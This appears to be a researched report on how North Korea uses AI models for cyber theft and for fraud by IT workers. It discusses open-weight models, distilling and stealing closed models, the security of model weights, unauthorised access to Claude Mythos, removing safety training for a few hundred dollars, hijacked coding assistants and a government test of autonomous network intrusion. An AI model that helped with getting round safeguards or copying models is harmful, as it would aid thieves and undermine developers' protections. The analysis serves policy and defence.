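Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that people who feared such models had in effect made a testable prediction and were about to be wrong. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability, but Lambert thought that even a leak of that model would have led to faster growth in attacks rather than a catastrophe. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed, as did the theft from Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, "but I'm nervous about it." He argues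 that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that cryptocurrency companies suffered enormous thefts long before this.

Lambert's test is weaker than it looks. If attackers run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, nobody may ever learn that they used it, so a lack of public evidence after a month or two doesn't tell us much. A rise in attacks wouldn't tell us much either, because hackers using closed models or no AI at all could equally have caused it.

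Restrictions would also have drawbacks. AISI warns about open weights but also notes that they let organisations keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models, and rules that held back American open-weight models would presumably make that worse.

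The strongest objection to American restrictions on open-weight models, in North Korea's case, is that they wouldn't apply to the models that matter most, which are Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), which treats Chinese AI as a threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Even if Washington had banned Ergo's release, North Korea could still have downloaded a better Chinese model.

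Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing their models. Krywko explains that by giving away Kimi K3, Moonshot could spread it far beyond its own computers. A company that has to turn customers away for lack of chips loses less business by letting others host its model. If this motive is important, American chip controls may be encouraging some of the releases that help North Korea, though nobody has shown that they do.

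Government agencies have mostly responded to these models with tests and warnings. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, found Kimi K3 better at hacking soon afterwards, and published a study of GLM-5.3 in September. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets that warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. Open models lag closed ones by some months, far longer than Z.ai's two-week delay. The lag helps defenders only if they have access to the closed models and use the time to prepare.

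Releasing a model is permanent, which is a good reason for caution beforehand, but no later restriction can take Kimi K3.1 Pro back. If every developer had stopped publishing on 3 December 2026, North Korea could have kept using that model indefinitely, and nine months later it would have been a year behind the best closed models. Such a halt would help a lot if the next generation brings abilities that current models lack, but much less if GLM-5.3 is already good enough for most of what North Korea's hackers want to do. Governments can still restrict the hardware needed to run models that are already public. One smuggled gaming card is enough for a 30-billion-weight model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a server with 1,500 gigabytes of memory, and a whole rack of GPUs if many people are to use it at once.

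## Could North Korea copy or steal a closed model?

The best closed models remain a few months ahead of anything North Korea can download. A state that doesn't want to wait could train its own model on a closed model's answers or steal the closed model's weights.

### How a model learns from another's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Engineers send the stronger model, called the teacher, a large set of questions and discard the poor answers. They then fine-tune the weaker model, called the student, on the rest until it tends to write as the teacher would. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

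Training a model on a closed model's answers can take little data and computing power. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. If each example contained 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a week on one old gaming card. The model's weights, compressed to 4 bits each, would just about fit on the four Titan XPs that Kim Il Sung University's researchers described.

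The student model mainly learns methods, such as how to break a problem into steps or when to use a tool. It can learn only what the teacher's answers show, and a small student can't store everything a large teacher has learned. Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but can preserve selected skills in a model that is cheaper to run.

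Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation sound dangerous, but the finding is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any task.

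### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies call the practice the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data taken from American models.

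Part of the case against DeepSeek is careless. The agencies say it used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1, its first well-known reasoning model. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. They also list an open-weight OpenAI model among Moonshot's sources, although anyone can download that model for free.

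Anthropic has published its own counts of exchanges, each one request to Claude and its answer, so the main accusation doesn't depend on those details.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
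| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. China's foreign ministry rejected the whole charge and told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

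Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. Anthropic says the middlemen who supply Chinese laboratories open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards. An American official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment.

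The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A rough calculation supports the second view, at least for most of the training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training data. A developer would still need the other 98 per cent and the chips to process it all. But the copied tokens may matter more than their share suggests, because they contain examples of long reasoning and tool use, which are rare on ordinary web pages.

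Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China "can never get ahead of us" because it distils American models. That would be true of a company that only imitated. The Shanghai researchers warned more mildly that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will have to wait for other people's breakthroughs.

### Distillation from Pyongyang

North Korea could probably get the answers it needs from a closed model. Its IT workers already open accounts under false names. At $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong closed model, 300 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million. North Korea could also buy answers second-hand. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. North Korea could then train any free Chinese model on the answers.

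Computing power is again the main limit. Training a 30-billion-weight student model on 300 billion tokens takes 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a thousand old gaming cards six weeks and four cards almost 30 years. A project the size of the one in Shanghai is much more realistic. North Korean engineers could copy one narrow skill this way, such as writing polished business English, if they were good enough at telling good answers from bad ones.

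North Korea has little reason to attempt more, because Chinese companies have already done the work and released the resulting models. If the American agencies are right about Kimi K3, anyone who downloads it also gets some of what Moonshot copied from Fable 5. American companies could not prevent this by closing every North Korean account.

The American agencies and Anthropic attribute the campaigns they describe to Chinese organisations, not North Korean ones. Genians' study of the hacking group Kimsuky found no large training datasets or fine-tuning files, which a distillation project would have left behind.

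### How well companies guard their weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, not an imitation. The American think tank RAND published the standard study of how to protect weights in 2024. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop.

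| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunists, such as criminals who send the same ransomware to everyone |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The best state agencies, when the target is a top priority |

In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. His talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, cites RAND's view that the research needed for SL5 might take five years. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 and credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar estimate but notes that companies don't publish their levels,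 so all these figures are informed guesses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since conceded that the company's security was not good enough for its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He added that no security incident had prompted the delay.

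SL3 isn't meant to stop a state, and the MSMT considers North Korea's hackers nearly as sophisticated as China's and Russia's. Before the Bybit theft, they spent months targeting a single administrator at the company that supplied the exchange's wallet system, according to Recorded Future. In 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said North Korean hackers had also stolen design drawings from two makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.

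None of this proves that North Korea could steal a frontier model's weights. A thief would have to find an enormous file and transfer it out of the company unnoticed, whereas stealing cryptocurrency requires only getting one fraudulent transfer approved. Recorded Future considers North Korea the state with the most to gain from restricted models, yet it cites no case of North Korea stealing weights. The lack of a cited case is weak evidence either way. Ladish argues that victims never detect most state hacking, since leaked American target lists include many operations that never became public. A company may also fail to notice that its weights were stolen, because copying them leaves the original file in place.

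Some model weights have leaked online without any hacking, and North Korea could have downloaded them. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model.

### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos

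Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, the day the company announced it in April 2026. They kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story appeared.

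*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this a breach of Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic said at the time that it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond an outside supplier's environment or affected its own systems (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

The group had access to Anthropic's service but not to the model's weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it found the accounts and look through any records of what they had asked. It could do neither to someone who held the weights. Refusals are also cheap to remove from a model once someone has its weights. Ladish's researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

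For a state with very few GPUs, however, access to a hosted model might be more useful than its weights. The forum users' requests to Mythos all ran on data-centre chips that somebody else had paid for. North Korean hackers could probably do more with a month of such access than by running the same model on their own gaming cards.

The incident is also a better guide to what North Korea might try. Recorded Future describes three routes to a restricted model: a contractor's employee who misuses real credentials, an impostor who gets hired, and a compromised supplier. North Korea has spent years getting its IT workers hired under false identities, and it attacked Bybit through a supplier. The people who gained access to Mythos were apparently hobbyists, and it took them less than a day.

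### What the file is worth without chips

Companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models. If a stolen one were as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, running it would take a server with eight of Nvidia's newest GPUs, though it could run very slowly on ordinary memory. North Korea could rent such a server for about $420,000 a year at $6 per GPU-hour, a trivial sum for a state that steals billions. But its hackers would have to put the stolen model on another company's machines while American intelligence was looking for it.

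The weights alone might not be enough to run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish instructions for running them, and free programs like Ollama automate most of the steps. A closed model may have an unusual design that only its maker's software supports. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a thief who took the software for chips they didn't have would need to rewrite much of it. Good engineers could do this, but it would take time.

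A stolen model's advantage shrinks as free models catch up with it. Raschka puts the best open-weight model three months behind the best closed one on sale, and Epoch AI puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If North Korean engineers took three months to get a stolen model working, it might be no better in general than one they could download, and its lead in hacking would last another three or four months.

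A stolen model would keep its value longer if its developer had not yet released it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that unreleased models need the strongest protection, partly because some have no safeguards. Even a few months of use could be enough for a thief who needs only one success. The Bybit theft brought in well over $1 billion, so even a small increase in the chance of a similar theft would be worth a great deal.

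North Korea could also make money from the weights without running them, by selling them or by demanding a ransom from the developer for not publishing them. Buyers would have to trust that the file was genuine, and the developer would have to trust that the thieves had kept no copy.

### A partner with chips

A partner with data centres would remove most of these obstacles. Russia is the obvious candidate, since it has already bought shells from North Korea and received its soldiers for the war in Ukraine. The Russian company Sber has the computers to run very large models, and a stolen American model could close Russia's gap with the frontier almost immediately. China has far more chips but less to gain, because its companies are already only months behind the American ones.

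The partner might pay in money or GPUs, or it might run the model and let North Korean hackers use it. The hackers would then be in much the same position as any customer of a hosted service, because the partner could read their questions and cut them off.

A partner could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. A user of a closed service sees only the tokens in the model's output, but someone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next token, so the smaller model learns much more from each example. No provider would limit the number of queries either. Russian engineers could in principle distil a stolen model into one small enough to run on North Korea's gaming cards. The smaller model would lack much of the original's ability but would be far better than anything North Korea could train alone.

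A weakness of this speculation is that Russia and China have excellent hackers of their own, so neither needs North Korea to steal for them. North Korea would have something to trade only if it succeeded where they had failed, or if they wanted someone else to take the blame.

### Defences and their limits

To counter distillation, Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, and can require users to prove who they are. It also shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful for training. The American agencies recommend that companies share what they find and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, though this could mislead honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

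Safeguards have had mixed results so far. Anthropic says they spoiled Z.ai's attempts to copy Fable's hacking skill, so Z.ai gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker protection. Alibaba seems to have been harder to discourage. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba's operators between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic's later figure for May to July works out at 1.6 million a day, either because the campaign grew or because Anthropic got better at detecting it.

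To prevent theft of weights, a company can give fewer people and machines access to them and let those machines run only approved programs. It can also limit how fast data leaves. A 1,500-gigabyte file takes 33 hours to send at 100 megabits per second but more than four months at 1 megabit per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice the theft. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic restricts which programs can run and limits outgoing data, but it enforces the data limits in its network, while SL4 requires them in the hardware.

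Stronger security is expensive and makes researchers' work harder. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes laboratories' security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, works on designs that companies could adopt.

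The forum users reached Mythos through a contractor, so guarding the weights would not have kept them out. Recorded Future recommends running restricted models on separate systems and vetting each outside person who gets access. Companies now often rely on a contractor's written assurances instead. Vetting would have to be thorough to catch North Korean impostors.

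## What have language models added to North Korea's hacking and fraud?

North Korean hackers were stealing on a large scale before language models could help them. In 2016 they tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and succeeded in stealing $81 million, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026). In March 2022 they stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from the network behind the online game Axie Infinity, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

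### The sums

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency thefts up to the end of 2023 | About $3 billion |
| Cryptocurrency thefts, January 2024 to September 2025 | $2.8 billion |
| Bybit alone, February 2025 (part of the $2.8 billion) | $1.5 billion |
| Further thefts reported by January 2026 | $400 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion |
| IT workers' earnings, per year since 2018 | $250 million to $600 million |

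The $2.8 billion is the MSMT's count, and Recorded Future gives the other cryptocurrency totals up to January 2026. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports American law enforcement's figure for Binance. Fortune (2025) cites the UN's estimate for the IT workers. The FBI's figure for Bybit is slightly higher than some others.

The Bybit theft accounts for more than half of what North Korea stole in those 21 months. The MSMT counted over 40 thefts, so the others averaged about $33 million at most. One large theft can therefore hide steady improvement, and theft totals can't show whether AI is helping. The Binance figure also overstates North Korea's gain, because the exchange's partners froze at least $3 billion of it within days.

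The FBI blames the same hacking group, which it calls TraderTraitor, for both Bybit and Binance. Bybit better shows what the group could do with little help from AI. Recorded Future's account of the months the group's hackers spent on a single administrator describes no use of a language model. 38 North also writes that North Korea's earlier successes didn't depend heavily on AI.

Investigators could easily have missed some use of AI, since a message polished by a chatbot looks much like one from a fluent speaker. But the theft mostly took patience and a convincing approach to one person. North Korean hackers had shown both before 2022, so they could probably have stolen over $1 billion in one operation without a language model.

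### What AI companies can see

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published the first detailed account of North Korean hackers using language models. Kimsuky, the spying group whose servers Genians later studied, had used OpenAI's models to find experts on Asian defence, read about known software flaws, write simple scripts and draft text that could be used for phishing (tricking people with fake messages). OpenAI closed the accounts and judged that its models, which are now very old, gave hackers only limited help beyond what ordinary tools already offered.

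OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes a second set of accounts, which the company tentatively linked to Kimsuky and to a group that steals money. The users asked for help fixing programs and writing messages to cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI found that they mostly asked about public information, and that its models either refused or provided nothing new. While using ChatGPT, one user also gave away the location of malicious files that security companies apparently hadn't seen before. OpenAI passed these on, and several antivirus programs now detect them.

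An AI company can see what people ask its own model and what the model answers, but not whether a hacker used an answer, whether a victim fell for the message, or what the same hacker asked another company's model. OpenAI's finding that hackers learned nothing new also doesn't account for any time they saved. A hacker who gets a script in two minutes instead of two hours can attack more people that week, even if he could have found the script elsewhere.

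Later reports describe similar uses. In February 2026 Google said that North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters had used its Gemini model to research defence companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. According to cyberwarrior76's summary of Microsoft's March 2026 report, AI makes the technical work easier, while people still choose the aims, targets and timing. Microsoft can see more of this activity than most AI companies because it also runs many customers' email and security software, but it usually has to guess whether a model wrote a well-written message.

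### Workers who depend on a chatbot

In August 2025, Anthropic found that North Korean IT workers were using Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work they were hired for. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed that bottleneck.

Records of conversations are good evidence that some workers can't program, because their questions reveal it. It is hard to estimate from the records how many workers are like that. Skilled workers ask for less help and are harder to notice, so Anthropic probably saw the weakest ones most clearly. It also couldn't see what employers thought of the work or where the pay went.

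AI also helps the workers disguise themselves. According to 38 North, deepfakes (realistic fake images or voices made with AI) became more common among them from the third quarter of 2025. Workers have changed their voices, sometimes to a woman's, and used software to remove background noise that might give them away. Models also help them hold several jobs at once.

Sabin reports that Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices and video, says North Koreans made up one in 343 job applications to its customers last year and one in 47 this year. That is a sevenfold increase, but Pindrop sells protection against this problem, and its detection or its mix of customers may have changed. Applications are also much easier to increase than earnings. A model can write a hundred tailored CVs in an afternoon, but the worker still has to get through each interview and do enough of the job to keep it.

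The UN's estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year can't show how much earnings have grown. It covers a period that began in 2018, when no language model could do a programmer's job, and its range is so wide that earnings could have doubled and stayed within it.

### Thirty-one hackers and $12 million

*Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Expel named HexagonalRodent and attributes with high confidence to North Korea. Its members pose as recruiters, offer software developers well-paid jobs and send them a coding test that contains malicious software. The group left a database open by mistake, and Expel copied it and used it to count victims.

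The database listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected computers. Wallets that the group added in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The database also listed 31 campaign numbers in six teams, so Hutchins thinks the group may have 31 members. The panel that displayed the data seems to have let managers compare their staff's results.

HexagonalRodent could have taken at most $12 million, though some accounts report that figure as the amount stolen. Many of the wallets needed a separate physical device to approve payments, and the database didn't contain the keys needed to spend the money. Expel traced funds from 13 wallets to an address that North Korea is known to use. That address has received just over $1.1 million since 2023, including around $500,000 in one month, but the money did not necessarily all come from this group. If 31 people did earn $500,000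 in a month, each would have made about $16,000. That is very high pay for low-skilled crime, but the total is tiny compared with the Bybit theft.

HexagonalRodent used ChatGPT, the programming tool Cursor and an AI website builder. The group used models to make websites and executive portraits for fake companies, and to write two new hacking tools. Expel knows that models wrote the tools because the group accidentally published some of its instructions to the model. The group's main malicious programs are older and heavily disguised, so Expel couldn't tell who or what wrote them. cyberwarrior76 describes the members as people who could not otherwise write code, but Hutchins shows only that their tools were unsophisticated.

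OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT and that it had found no novel capabilities. This doesn't contradict Expel's findings, because the group spread its requests over several companies and much of what it needed was ordinary office work, such as a website and a believable staff page.

Hutchins had argued that language models would not make malicious software much easier to produce, because they repeat well-documented techniques, which security programs recognise best. HexagonalRodent partly changed his mind, because mediocre code was good enough for its attacks. The group targets individuals, most of whom have no such protection on their own computers. Even the expensive security software at a few companies raised no alarm at first, apparently because the group had chosen programming languages that are unusual for malware but normal on a developer's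 machine.

AI helped some of the targets too. Several developers asked a model to check the coding test before running it. The best models often found the trap easily, and some of these developers publicly exposed the false recruiters. The hackers then began asking American models to inspect their tests, probably to learn what would escape notice.

### The argument over Binance

The Binance theft used the same lure, a fake job interview, on a much richer victim. It also began with a tampered software download, according to Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*. Binance traced the operation to June. On 20 October the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers, and at the end of the month they emptied the wallets in as little as 20 minutes.

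People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's founder, blames AI for it. But the article quotes him as saying "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," which is about hacking in general. Zhao also has reason to prefer an explanation that applies to everyone, because the company he founded has just lost $6.3 billion.

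Speed is the better argument for AI's involvement, but it is evidence of automation, which is much older than language models. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, told Sabin that the transactions came too fast for a person to have approved each one, and that a computer must have made them. The laundering was just as quick, with thousands of transactions that Greig calls seemingly automated. A competent programmer can write a script that makes a thousand payments in a row, and banks have run such programs for decades. A model might have helped write the script, but the speed of the payments is no evidence of that.

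Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the Binance hackers did not need AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he goes through the steps, from the fake recruiter to an engineer's excessive permissions, and concludes, "None of it required a model." In his view, the new element was that the victim had AI. Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so the emphasis on fake interviews suits its business. Still, his description matches Binance's statement, as reported in The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

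Segal shows that TraderTraitor could have done all this without a model, but its members may well have used one to prepare the fake interview or to understand Binance's software. Nobody has published evidence that they did. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) treats AI's contribution to such thefts as still to come. A commentator quoted in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) likewise takes the theft as a sign of future AI attacks, but this forecast is little evidence of what happened in October.

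Binance's own tool is therefore the only AI with a documented part in the theft, but there are signs that this was not an isolated case. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google found that a group it suspects is North Korean had abused AI coding assistants in several attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. These assistants are of little use without access to a great deal of a company's code and many of its internal systems, so companies grant it. A hacker who takes over an employee's computer may get that access too. Chip controls and account closures can't prevent this, because the hackers use AI that the victims have already bought and connected to their systems.

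### More of the same, or something new?

cyberwarrior76 argues that AI multiplies the output of North Korea's low-skilled staff and has produced no breakthrough among its best hackers. The public record supports this. The clearest cases of dependence on AI are IT workers and HexagonalRodent, while the two largest thefts needed no model that anyone can identify. The record is biased in the same direction, though, because careless hackers leave databases open and careful ones don't. In Binance's case the attackers destroyed many of their tools and traces as they went.

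Recorded Future argues that language models would bring in more money for missiles even without a breakthrough, because stealing from exchanges takes a lot of labour at every stage. It guesses that productivity would rise by 20 to 30 per cent. The MSMT's total is about $1.6 billion a year, and 20 to 30 per cent of that is $320 million to $480 million. The same gain for the IT workers would bring in $50 million to $180 million.

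Weak hackers would struggle to supply that much. If HexagonalRodent had managed to take the full $12 million in three months, that would come to $48 million a year. North Korea would need at least seven such groups, all working at that maximum rate, to reach the bottom of Recorded Future's range. Most of the money comes from a few enormous thefts by the best teams, while most of the evidence of help from AI comes from other operations. If cyberwarrior76 is right about who benefits, Recorded Future's figure is probably too high for now.

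Recorded Future also assumes that time saved turns into money at a steady rate. A hacker who prepares twice as fast can approach twice as many engineers, but only a limited number of exchanges have a billion dollars to lose, and each big theft makes the others more careful. Laundering the money also takes time and trustworthy middlemen. Not every extra dollar goes to weapons, either. 38 North says the IT workers' earnings also pay for ports and other building projects.

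Language models do give individual workers new abilities, even though North Korea has placed programmers abroad for years. A man who couldn't program two years ago can now hold a programming job at a foreign company. That matters because North Korea was short of people it could train to that standard. With language models, and without GPUs of its own, the state can use people it would previously have rejected and keep its best graduates for targets like Binance. This is probably the largest effect of language models on North Korean crime so far.

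### The British test

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that make it harder to rule out a new ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted by its designers for a model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

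| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in earlier tests. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

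The conditions were easier than in a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real exchange has staff who watch for intruders and can disconnect a machine. Breaking in is also only part of a theft. At Bybit the hackers had to get a fraudulent transfer approved, and Zero Energy included no such step.

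These results don't contradict cyberwarrior76's description of North Korea's past operations, but they mean it can no longer serve as a forecast. The argument that AI helps only weak hackers, and only with simple tasks, depended on the models being worse than an expert. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured network by itself for less than the price of a cheap phone. If a group like HexagonalRodent had such a model without its safeguards, its members could attempt intrusions that only North Korea's best teams can manage now.

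The state would gain more from making additional attempts than from new abilities, because TraderTraitor can already break into well-defended companies. A thousand attempts at the median price would cost $168,000, and one success on the scale of Bybit would bring in almost nine thousand times that amount. Recorded Future's guess of 20 to 30 per cent would then look low.

As far as anyone knows, North Korea doesn't have such a model. Epoch AI estimates that the best models it can download are six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking. It might therefore be able to download an equal of GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC already tells all organisations that the pace of AI has changed the risks they face. Companies can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, and an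 exchange with billions to protect can afford to spend far more than $168 a time.

### Closing accounts

AI companies mostly respond to North Korean users by banning them, but often need outside help to find them. OpenAI found the accounts described in its 2025 report after a tip from another company. Expel told OpenAI and Cursor about HexagonalRodent, and Cursor then blocked the user and the internet addresses involved. But in a 2025 case that Hutchins describes, Anthropic already knew about a set of North Korean hackers when they registered, and closed their accounts before they had sent any requests.

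A ban does little harm to a North Korean user who can open another account, and the IT workers are especially good at using false identities. It is most disruptive in the middle of a working week, when someone who needs Claude for every task may have to explain to his employer why he can no longer program. But he can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one, as Kimsuky seems to have prepared to do. Older free models can write good English and ordinary web pages, so bans can't take those abilities away for long.

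Bans are more useful where no free model is good enough yet. A hacker who wants to break into a network like Zero Energy currently needs a closed model and has to get past its safeguards. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hacker can try again after a refusal, but a long attack requires many successful requests, and repeated refusals make an account easier to spot.

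OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, but this helps only if it recognises which accounts those are. A North Korean with a stolen American identity, a job at a real company and a year of normal programming questions would look like a low-risk customer.

### Checking who people are

Employers also struggle to verify the identity of the people they hire. Platforms that require proof of identity have asked applicants for photographs and live checks, but 38 North reports that North Koreans got past these before they used deepfakes, by manipulating the pictures they submitted. Better deepfake detection would not have stopped that, so it won't be enough on its own now.

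Any automatic check also produces false alarms. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of North Korean applicants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. At Pindrop's earlier rate of one North Korean applicant in 343, about 95 per cent of the people flagged would be honest. At one in 47, the share falls to 72 per cent, still far too high for an employer to reject everyone flagged. Someone has to look at each case, and a small company with one recruiter may not do this.

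The hackers in the Binance case posed as the employer, so identity checks on new staff would not have protected the company. Segal recommends that people run a stranger's code only in a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards), never on a work computer. He points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that he was looking for another job. Companies could remove that reason at no cost by promising in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

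Recorded Future recommends that companies meet job candidates in person. A meeting would defeat voice filters, altered photographs and chatbot answers, but it costs a plane ticket for each finalist, and many companies hire remotely partly to avoid that expense. North Korea can also pay a local stand-in to attend, as it already pays Americans to keep its workers' company laptops in their homes, but the stand-in would have to answer the technical questions without help.

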